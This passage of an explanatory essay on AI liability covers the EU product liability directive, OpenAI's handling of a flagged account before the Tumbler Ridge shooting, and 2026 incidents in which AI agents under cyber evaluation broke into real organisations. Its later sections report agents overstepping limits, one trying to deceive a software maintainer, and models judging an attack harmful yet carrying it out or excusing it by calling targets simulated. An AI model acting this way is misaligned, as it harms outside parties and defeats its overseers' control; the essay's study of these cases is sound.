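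A manufacturer can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after it sold the product. The company can't use this defence for the alarm, because the directive doesn't allow it for defects caused by software, including updates, that remains within the manufacturer's control. The directive doesn't require companies to provide updates, but a company that can supply an update needed for safety and fails to also loses the defence.

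The company's last resort is the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company's own ignorance is no excuse. The test also applies to the whole period in which the company controlled the product, which here includes 2028. The defence should fail because testers could have discovered the defect by pressing the button fifty times and then lighting a fire.

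The defence would generally succeed for the batch of ordinary alarms described earlier, whose fault no test could have revealed, so the directive is not a pure rule of strict liability. Member states can keep existing laws that remove the defence, or remove it for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so. The defence also means that Matthias's argument could still apply in some cases, since a learning system might develop a fault that no possible test would have found. But the company has to prove this, and it is hard to prove that nobody anywhere could have discovered the fault.

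The court can reduce Ana's compensation if she was partly at fault, and falling asleep with a pan on the stove may count as fault. The landlord's failure to test the alarm is not grounds for a reduction. A clause in the terms of sale limiting the company's liability would not affect her claim.

| Ana's loss | Amount | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical bills and lost wages | €14,000 | Yes |
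| Furniture | €3,000 | Yes |
| Recovering family photographs from a damaged hard drive | €400 | Yes |
| A laptop she used only for work | €1,500 | No |
| The alarm itself, if she had bought it | €90 | No |

Before any reduction, she could recover €17,400, plus compensation for pain and suffering if Belgian law allows it. If the smoke had left her with a recognised psychological illness, that would also count as an injury. The baker downstairs, who lost two days' trade when firefighters closed the street, gets nothing under the directive, which does not cover purely financial losses.

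That exclusion matters a good deal for software, which often costs people money without hurting anyone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as payments for their users. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves, and the directive would not help them recover the money from the agent's developer. It would not have helped the people who received false Robodebt bills either. Discrimination and privacy breaches alone are not grounds for a claim under the directive, though other laws may cover them.

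Disclosure in the lawsuit could also show Ana what the alarm had learned and whether anyone had tested it, which is part of what answerability requires. But the company could avoid much of this disclosure by offering her a generous settlement early, and she might then be paid in full without ever finding out why the alarm didn't sound.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission also proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, to help people who sue over someone's fault rather than a defective product. It would have let courts order defendants to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. It might have helped a job applicant rejected because of a carelessly built, discriminatory program, who has no injury that product liability law would compensate.

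The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties supporting the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, split in October 2026 over whether to revive it. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that when a phone charger explodes, nobody calls it innovative and people hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a law that also covers the testing and development of AI.

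Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right politician, replied that Europe already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and needs less regulation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has also said the Act is enough to deal with the risks of AI agents, according to an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The interview also lists Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, among the members of Parliament who see gaps in the law, so the disagreement does not follow party lines exactly.

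Van Sparrentak's comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the new product liability directive already treats software much like a phone charger. Someone injured by a chatbot will have a claim without any further law. Her point about testing is stronger, because under the directive a developer is not liable for a product it has neither put on the market nor put into service, and only natural persons, not companies, can claim compensation. If an experimental AI agent breaks into another firm's computers during a test, that firm has to rely on whatever national law offers.

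The AI Act does not fill this gap. It lets regulators demand information from developers and fine them, which may prevent some harm, but a fine does not compensate the firm whose computers the agent broke into. The centre-right's argument about timing is stronger. Courts have not yet applied the new directive, and it would be reasonable to see how far its presumptions help claimants before adding more. That is a reason to wait before changing the rules for people like Ana, who already have a claim, but it is little reason to make the rejected job applicant or the hacked firm wait, because the directive does not cover their losses.

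## The Tumbler Ridge shooting: an automated flag and the duty to warn

The lawsuits over Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine are mostly about what a chatbot wrote, but those over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, are also about OpenAI not phoning in a warning.

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. Eight months earlier, software that scans ChatGPT conversations for signs of danger had flagged her account. OpenAI's staff reviewed the account and closed it, but did not tell the police.

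The families argue that ChatGPT was a defective product and that OpenAI was negligent in not reporting the shooter. The negligence claim would be the same if she had typed her plans into an ordinary diary app and its staff had read them.

### What OpenAI admits and what others allege

OpenAI described its handling of the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister sixteen days after the shooting. According to the letter, signed by vice-president O'Leary (2026), reviewers considered in June 2025 whether to refer Van Rootselaar's account to the police, but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which the company says it discovered only after her name became public.

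The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police, but their leaders decided against it (The Next Web, 2026). The lawsuits claim that OpenAI executives put image ahead of safety (Bond, 2026).

| | What OpenAI says | What the lawsuits allege |
|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers found | Nothing that met the threshold for a referral | A credible threat of gun violence against real people |
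| Who decided not to call the police | People applying the company's referral standards, with no public relations motive | The public relations side of the company, with the approval of Sam Altman, the chief executive |
| The second account | OpenAI did not know about it until after the shooting | OpenAI failed to act when she returned |

The allegation about public relations is the most damaging, but there is little evidence for it so far. The complaint makes it "on information and belief", meaning that the claimant believes it but has no first-hand knowledge of it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was absolutely false that Chris Lehane, the executive the lawsuits name, was involved in the original decision.

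Altman has apologised to the town in a letter quoted in NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026): "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement." Here he admits that OpenAI failed to report the shooter, but not that the law required a report.

### The duty to warn

People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from somebody else. A man who overhears a threat on a train can legally say nothing, even if we think he should report it. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976.

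In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital in Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly and let him go because he seemed rational, and the psychologist's superior ordered that nobody take further steps to confine him. No one told Tarasoff or her parents. Poddar killed her about two months later.

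The court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect the person a patient is likely to attack. This duty arises when the therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that the patient poses a serious danger of violence. Reasonable care may mean warning the potential victim, telling the police or doing something else. The court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, which the man on the train doesn't have with the stranger he overhears.

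California later narrowed the duty. In 1980 the same court rejected a claim against a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood and who then killed one. Because he had not singled out a particular child, there was no identifiable person to warn. The legislature then made therapists liable for failing to warn only when a patient has told them of a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

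### Whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted rather like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

OpenAI's reply is correct but doesn't settle much, since California's courts have found special relationships outside therapy, for example between universities and their students. A better test is whether the reasons for the therapist's duty apply here. One reason is that patients tell therapists things they tell nobody else, and some people do the same with chatbots. But a therapist has met the patient, has trained for years to judge how dangerous people are, and sees perhaps forty patients, while a chatbot has hundreds of millions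 of users. The 1980 ruling is another obstacle, because if Van Rootselaar never mentioned her school or anybody in it, there was no particular person to warn.

Choosing to run a detection system seems a weak basis for saying that OpenAI had a duty to warn. The law sometimes holds people liable for carelessness in a protective job they volunteered for, usually because they made matters worse or because others relied on them. If you go indoors because I offered to watch your children at the pool, I can't wander off. But parents in Tumbler Ridge didn't know that OpenAI's reviewers existed, so they could not have relied on them, and the review probably left their children in no more danger than if there had been no review. A duty that came from running a detection system would also, oddly, exempt companies that don't look for threats.

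Morally, the reviewers' knowledge matters more than the detection system. Suppose a postman sees through a window that an old man is lying on the floor. He should call an ambulance, even though checking on people isn't part of his job. He has that duty because he saw the man and can easily call. An OpenAI employee who read the conversations and believed that children were in danger would have much the same duty, whatever California law requires of therapists.

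The company may also have a duty to check whether anyone is using its product to plan an attack. That duty has a different source: it comes from selling a product that can help someone do this.

### What a company knows before anyone reads the flag

Maya Gebala, who was 12, was shot three times at close range and survived with a catastrophic brain injury. Her parents, who are suing OpenAI in British Columbia, claim that the company had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass killing, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). Whether their claim is true depends partly on when OpenAI is alleged to have known this.

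Before a person opened the file, the company had stored the messages, ChatGPT had replied to them, and the company's software had flagged them. But no employee yet had any belief about Van Rootselaar, and it is strange to say that a company knows something when nobody in it does. A clinic that receives a letter about a patient's cancer doesn't know about the cancer while the envelope is sealed.

The clinic can still be at fault for leaving the envelope sealed. Responsibility requires only that someone knew or could have known, and the rule in *Tarasoff* also covers what a therapist should have concluded. A company that left its flags unread for months could not plead ignorance. How much a flag reveals determines how quickly the company has to read it and whether it should act before doing so.

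### A million false alarms

Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 100 of them are planning a killing. A classifier, which is software that sorts cases into categories, flags all 100. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

0.001 × 999,999,900 ≈ 1,000,000 false flags.

Only about one flagged user in 10,000 is a planner. If the software automatically sent every name to the police, officers would visit 9,999 innocent people for each real planner, and they would soon stop following up. All 100 planners would be on the list, but the company would not have given the police a useful warning about any of them.

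A classifier can still be the first step. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which trained staff assess flagged accounts in context, because automated systems may miss a user's intent, and send the most worrying cases for deeper investigation. Suppose each of those stages keeps 90% of the planners and 1% of the harmless users it receives.

| Stage | Harmless users left | Planners left | Share who are planners |
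|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | About 1 billion | 100 | 0.00001% |
| After the classifier | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After a first human review | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| After a deeper investigation | 100 | 81 | 45% |

The police could investigate 181 people, but the reviewers would have dismissed 19 planners whom the software caught. The work is also affordable, since at ten minutes a flag the first review would take about 167,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly a hundred people.

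The same arithmetic explains why a defibrillator can be less accurate. The American Heart Association's target allows a device to advise a shock for almost 1% of normal rhythms, nearly ten times the false-alarm rate in this example. That rate is tolerable because bystanders attach the pads only to people who have collapsed, many of whom need a shock. A classifier scans a billion users without any such selection beforehand.

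If better software reduced the classifier's false alarms to one per million users, it would produce about 1,000 false flags alongside the 100 real ones, and sending them all to the police might be reasonable. OpenAI already includes reasoning models among its detection tools. But a company would struggle to find out how many planners its software had missed, since it would hear about most of them only after an attack. Somebody would also have to make the moral choice of how many innocent people the police may visit for each planner caught.

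### Over-reporting and missed threats

OpenAI said it was cautious because "over-enforcement" could harm young people, for example if police turned up unannounced. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, call this concern "not entirely unreasonable" but say a company should not settle the question alone. They also warn that a law requiring companies to report flagged conversations would mean surveillance on a scale that fits badly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms.

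Many users already dislike being monitored. Al-Sibai reports that people were furious when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it scanned conversations and might pass threats to the police. If users respond by hiding their thoughts, the company will find fewer threats, and fewer troubled people will get a reply urging them to seek help.

A dissenting judge made the same objection in *Tarasoff*, predicting that patients would avoid treatment or be less open with therapists, and that violence would increase. There is some evidence for this. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. That seems very large for a rule that concerns only the small share of killers who see therapists, so I would not put much weight on the exact figure, but it is a reason to doubt that more warnings necessarily mean fewer deaths.

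Over-reporting is a strong objection to sending the police a million names, but a much weaker one to reporting a single account that trained reviewers wanted to report. The reviewers may have been mistaken, and a teenager who writes violent fiction doesn't deserve a frightening visit. But the police can begin with quieter steps, such as checking whether there are guns in the house.

OpenAI's requirement that a threat be imminent also looks like a mistake. The reviewers may have been right in June 2025 that the attack was not imminent, since it was eight months away. It makes sense to require imminence before police break down a door, but they can do more about a plan when they learn of it months ahead.

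### What OpenAI changed

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that reviewers could refer a user even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account it closed in June 2025 under the new criteria. The company also promised a direct line to the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

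O'Leary dates the work on the criteria to "several months" before the letter. If the new criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already closed and might have found Van Rootselaar's in time. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, later asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

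OpenAI has also made its public wording firmer. In 2025 it said it "may refer" imminent threats to the police, and in April 2026 it said "we notify law enforcement". That could matter in a future case, because people can now say they relied on OpenAI to give a warning.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). Outsiders can't tell whether that is too many or too few without knowing how many accounts the company flagged or how many referrals concerned real plans. OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 and to tighten limits on the weapons information ChatGPT gives teenagers, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026).

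### The courts and the legislatures

Gebala's parents sued in British Columbia in March 2026. Seven suits followed in a federal court in San Francisco in April, and thirty more in September. Further suits from the provincial government and the school district brought the total in California to 41 by November.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because the witnesses and records are there. The families replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could leave some of them with little compensation. In November OpenAI asked the judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, to dismiss all 41 suits, arguing that it had no duty to warn and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. The free speech argument may help OpenAI against claims about what ChatGPT wrote, but it has little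 to do with whether an employee should have called the police.

Corley has not yet ruled on the duty to warn. On 3 December she ordered that most of the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for material on weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed. It is also challenging a demand for documents from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). A company may have good reasons to protect its users' messages, but the relatives are owed an explanation, and they can't check OpenAI's version without the records.

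OpenAI also denies any duty to warn in a case about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. The company says it could not have known what the gunman was planning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That is a real defence if nobody at OpenAI had read his conversations, though the widow could ask why nobody had. The defence is harder to make for Tumbler Ridge, where staff had read the messages and discussed calling the police.

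Legislators have mostly made proposals. Canadian ministers threatened to legislate unless OpenAI changed its practices, according to The Logic. Florida's attorney general wants heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors for companies whose chatbots play a role in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants companies to be required to report violent threats. Owen and Hayes prefer a regulator that oversees the thresholds and can inspect how companies apply them. Their approach seems better, since a company penalized only for failing to report would have a strong incentive to send the police its 10,000 doubtful cases.

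### How a flag can close a responsibility gap

Matthias and Sparrow feared that machines would leave nobody able to foresee a harm, and so nobody to blame for it. OpenAI's detection software may have done the reverse when it flagged Van Rootselaar's account and brought her messages to employees who could report them. Until then, she was one user among hundreds of millions, and no employee had reason to think about her. If she had carried out the attack without being flagged, people could have criticised OpenAI for not looking harder, but no individual would have been to blame for ignoring her messages.

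It doesn't follow that anyone at OpenAI is culpable. Reviewers see many violent fantasies that come to nothing, and any warning sign looks clearer after a massacre than it did before. A manager who honestly judged that this was another fantasy may have made a reasonable mistake, but one who agreed that the danger was real and kept quiet for fear of bad publicity would deserve severe blame. The employees who urged a referral did at least part of their duty, although anyone who was sure that lives were in danger could have called the police without permission, at some risk to their job. The chat logs should show what information the reviewers had, but internal messages or testimony will be needed to show why the company stayed silent.

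## AI agents that broke into other companies: could the system itself be responsible?

The software that flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account could only sort messages and show them to people. AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, can do much more. In 2026, several agents broke into the computers of organisations unconnected to the tests the agents were taking. Nobody had told them to, so some people wonder whether the agents themselves could be responsible.

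### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased prototype, could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the test ran in an isolated environment, and the company had deliberately switched off safeguards that normally block such attacks. The models reached the internet, inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion.

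Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. It later found a fourth incident, which it described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left a connection open. The three models in the first disclosure reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

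| Model | What its written reasoning concluded | What it did next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The company was real, though in two of four runs it reasoned that the company must still be part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The attack would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but this was a simulation, partly because the date was 2026 | Continued |
| An internal research model | The target was real and had no connection with the exercise | Stopped |

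The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* quotes two experts who saw the Hugging Face intrusion differently. Hannes Cools, a social scientist, said that describing the agent as acting on its own shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI, since people had decided to switch off the safeguards. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher, said that as far as anyone could tell, the agent had carried out the hack "all by itself".

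Nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. But Branch (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, points out that OpenAI chose to build models with these abilities, set their objective and decided which safeguards to leave off. It was the developer, deployer and operator. It also can't easily claim that a break-out was unforeseeable, because such models are tested in isolated environments precisely to stop them from reaching anything outside. Anthropic has a slightly better excuse, since it didn't know about the open connection, but it admits that more careful checks could have found it.

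None of this rules out that the machine is also responsible. Two burglars can both be guilty of the same burglary, and a company and its agent could both be to blame for the same intrusion.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident that month. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the institute's test in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it attacked a real software project and tried to deceive its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

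The model's reasoning had described the maintainer as a "persona" invented for the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether that mistake explained the attack. The researchers took the model's working notes from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator producing the responses so that nobody could get hurt, or asked it whether the attack would be harmful and whether it was within the rules.

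After about four additions of new information, the model began answering more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But the additions didn't change how often it attacked, and even with all 16 it attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the notes, and the model attacked in only three of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models in the experiment also often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. But for three of the five, the gap was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

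Mythos 5's answers passed Joshua May's test of moral competence because they changed when the reasons changed, but its actions failed the test. A developer who tests a model's ethics only by asking it questions could therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. An instruction to stop also had far more effect on Mythos 5 than the fact that a real person would suffer, which looks more like obeying a rule than caring about its purpose.

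People also act against what they say is right. A man who teaches his children that cheating is wrong and then cheats on his taxes understands his duty, which is partly why we blame him. So a gap between the model's words and its actions does not by itself prove that it lacks moral understanding.

The tax cheat, however, presumably knows that he is cheating when he does it. Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which a model attacked, depending on the model. The other runs show no sign of a struggle between conscience and temptation. They look more like the behavior of an employee who passes the company's ethics course and never thinks about it again. We would blame that employee too, but only because we assume he could have thought about it.

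However, one finding suggests that harm to a real person carried some weight in the models' reasoning. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, such as that anyone whose project contains a file for AI coding assistants must be an AI. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. Otherwise, it is hard to see why the errors would all help to excuse the harm. But the models may have learned only the form of an excuse from the many human excuses in their training data.

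An obvious weakness of the experiments is that the maintainer really was simulated, and the models may have noticed. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out for that reason. They also suspect that Opus 5.5, which never attacked, did better partly because it was more aware that it might be being tested. Good conduct in a test is therefore not clear evidence of moral understanding either.

### The analogy with companies

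The philosopher Christian List gives the best-known argument that an artificial system could be responsible, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). People already blame companies and courts punish them, although a company has no brain or feelings. A company does have goals, procedures for forming a view of the facts, and the ability to act on both. Its decisions can also differ from what any of its members would have decided alone. List argues that if these features are enough to make a company responsible, they could also make a machine responsible.

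List's conditions for responsibility are roughly these:

- The system can make judgements about what is right and wrong, and act on them.
- It has the information it needs to make those judgements.
- It has control over which option it takes.

This argument is appealing because it could fill a responsibility gap. People could blame the company for the 1987 ferry disaster even though no individual seemed guilty enough, and perhaps they could similarly blame an AI agent when every engineer had been careful.

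Mythos 5 seems to fail the first condition, because it produced the right judgement when asked but didn't act on it. It had the information after 16 additions to its notes, and it could have stopped. List claims only that some systems could qualify, not that existing ones do. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes work only if they function as moral agents or somebody has arranged to take on the liability.

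The analogy also leaves out that blaming a company works because the blame reaches people who can respond to it. Directors can feel ashamed, shareholders lose money when the company pays a fine, and staff can change how it operates. If a court blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, the only people who could respond would be at OpenAI, which the court could have blamed directly.

### Moral zombies

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that no algorithm can be a moral agent unless it can feel. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person but without experiences. A moral zombie would behave as a moral person does, helping the injured and apologising for its mistakes, but it would feel nothing.

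Véliz argues that a system that feels nothing could not be responsible because it would not understand what it was doing. It would have to know what pain is like to understand what it means to hurt someone. Its values would be at most a list of items with numbers for their importance. Because it can't feel, it can't value anything, and so it can't act for moral reasons.

A lack of feeling would explain how a model could produce a sound answer about harm and then carry out an attack. But some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they still know that it is wrong to burn somebody. Véliz could reply that they feel fear, grief and humiliation, which is enough to understand why suffering matters. That is plausible, and a system with no feelings of any kind would lack this basis for understanding.

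Companies are a harder case for Véliz's view, since they don't feel anything either. The natural answer is that a company's members do feel, and they supply the understanding. If so, List's analogy between companies and AI systems doesn't hold for an agent that acts without people.

One problem with Véliz's argument is that it makes an agent's conduct irrelevant to whether it is responsible. An agent that stopped every time it found a real person in its path, for ten years, would be no more responsible than Mythos 5. The argument's conclusion about current models also depends on their having no feelings, which most people believe but nobody knows how to prove.

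### Whether an optimiser can respond to a norm

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on consciousness. Sarma distinguishes rules from norms. A rule forbids a particular output, and an engineer can program it. A norm, such as "do not assert something without good evidence", applies to endless situations that nobody has listed in advance.

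According to Sarma, a system needs two capacities to be governed by norms. It must be able to treat some limits as absolute, rather than weigh them against benefits, and to stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing would get a better result. Sarma compares a pilot with an autopilot whose instruments contradict each other in a storm. The autopilot keeps calculating the best course from bad data, while the pilot stops trusting it because carrying on would be unacceptable.

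Sarma argues that language models trained on human feedback can't have either capacity. The training combines truthfulness, politeness, safety and everything else into a single score, so enough of one value can outweigh any other. On this view, the models are sophisticated instruments, and more of the same training won't make them agents.

The AISI results largely fit Sarma's argument, since the model kept pursuing its task whatever it learned about the maintainer. But Sarma infers too much about behaviour from training. A process that selects for a single score need not produce something that maximises that score. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced people who use contraception and die for their principles. Anthropic's research model also stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Sarma could say that the model only imitated responding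 to a norm, but would then need to show how to tell the imitation from the real thing.

It is easier to defend a more modest conclusion, that this kind of training does not guarantee that a model will treat any limit as absolute. This does little to settle whether a machine could ever be responsible, but it is enough reason for a company not to rely on training alone when it switches off the other safeguards.

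### Suing the software

A legislature could make an AI agent a legal person without settling whether it is morally responsible. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants for practical reasons and can grant separately. An AI agent could be sued and penalized, for example, without getting the right to vote.

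Leibo and colleagues' best example is a ship. If a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. A court that could treat the agent as a defendant could seize its money or shut it down.

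That might be useful for an agent with no owner, but it would have done little for Hugging Face, which learned within days that the intruder belonged to one of the richest AI companies in the world. It could even have made matters worse. Suppose a company registers its agent as a legal person and gives it $1 million, and the agent then does $20 million of damage. A victim who can sue only the agent gets $1 million and bears the other $19 million, while the company pays nothing more.

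The legislature could solve the problem by requiring the agent to carry $20 million of insurance, but it could require the same of the company without granting the agent personhood. Software is also easy to copy, unlike a ship, so an owner who loses one copy of an agent can start another that afternoon.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised this worry about liability shields in 2017, the year the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Making an AI system a separate legal person would also let defendants get around California's ban on blaming the machine.

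Pope Leo XIV raised a related objection on 30 October 2026. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility. He also said that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. His point about responsibility is strongest when an identifiable company can be held responsible, as in all the 2026 incidents. It is weaker for Leibo and colleagues' ownerless agent, but even there personhood might encourage people to release agents without owners. It would be better to require whoever releases an agent to arrange for someone to answer for it after they are gone.

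### Sharing responsibility with the machine

Hyungrae Noh, a philosopher at Pusan National University in South Korea, proposes a middle position. Noh accepts that AI systems lack the understanding, experience and intentions that blame normally requires, and that the people who make and use them often can't foresee the harm. According to EMSNow's *Pusan National University Study Reveals Need for a Shared Responsibility*, Noh therefore wants programmers, users, developers and AI agents to share a duty to deal with harm, even harm that nobody intended or expected.

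The proposal builds on Luciano Floridi's idea that people should monitor AI systems, modify them, and disconnect or delete them when necessary. It extends this duty to the systems themselves if they are autonomous enough. Under the proposal, an agent that notices it has entered a hospital's network by mistake should stop, report what it did and help repair the damage.

An agent should certainly behave that way, but it is less clear what calling this the agent's duty adds. If the agent doesn't stop, the hospital can't usefully complain to it, and its developers are the ones who can fix the fault. One could instead say that the developers have a duty to build agents that stop, without losing anything practical.

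Sharing responsibility can also reduce the others' share, as it did for Tesla in Miami. If a future jury could assign 40% of the fault for an intrusion to an AI agent with no money, nobody would pay that 40%. Noh, who is writing about moral duties rather than damages, could avoid this problem by saying that the machine's share never reduces anyone else's. Kiener takes the same view of responsibility shared among people.

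### Why hacking law fits badly

The American law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a crime. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether a company could be liable under this law when the intruder is an autonomous agent.

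It is difficult to find anyone who had the required intention. A company normally commits a crime of this kind through an employee who acts on its behalf with a guilty mind, and no OpenAI employee is known to have intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. The agent planned the intrusion, but the law does not treat it as having a mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes this as a responsibility gap in criminal law.

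Criminal law has long held people responsible when they use others as unwitting tools. If someone gives a courier a parcel of drugs and says it contains books, the sender is guilty and the courier is not, because only the sender has a guilty mind. In the July intrusion, neither the agent nor the people running it had one. It would be different if an engineer had noticed the agent inside Hugging Face and let it continue to see how far it would get.

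Treating the agents as if they had minds wouldn't make the law much easier to apply. A human tester who sincerely believed that a target was part of the exercise would not have meant to enter it without permission. Mythos 5 might therefore have a defence, however poor its reasons for thinking it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 would have a weaker one because it had recognised that the company was real, although the damage to the company is the same in either case.

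British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. The firm asks whether releasing a dangerous system negligently or recklessly should also be an offence. It adds that the next company in OpenAI's position will find it harder to say it could not have foreseen the result.

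Krook proposes several new offences, including one for knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards and strict liability for developers whose systems cause public harm. The first would need careful drafting. OpenAI's staff switched off safeguards on purpose, but they did it to measure how dangerous the models were, which somebody ought to do before the models are released to the public. The staff should be judged on whether they took enough care to contain the test.

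A victim could sue instead, but the American hacking law is not much help there either. It allows civil claims, but expressly not for the negligent design of software. Hugging Face would probably do better with an ordinary negligence claim. (Members of Congress had other remedies in mind, and introduced a bill citing the intrusion on 23 July, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.)

### Risky agents without intentions

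In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that if liability depends on intention and AI programs have none, people could escape liability by using a program to do what they would otherwise do themselves. To prevent this, they propose that the law treat the program as a risky agent acting on behalf of its principals, the people and companies that design, deploy and use it. The law would judge those principals by objective standards that don't depend on the program's intention.

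An objective standard looks at conduct, not at what was in anyone's mind. The law already has several:

- It can presume that an actor intended the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it did.
- It can require reasonable care, as in negligence.
- It can impose strict liability.

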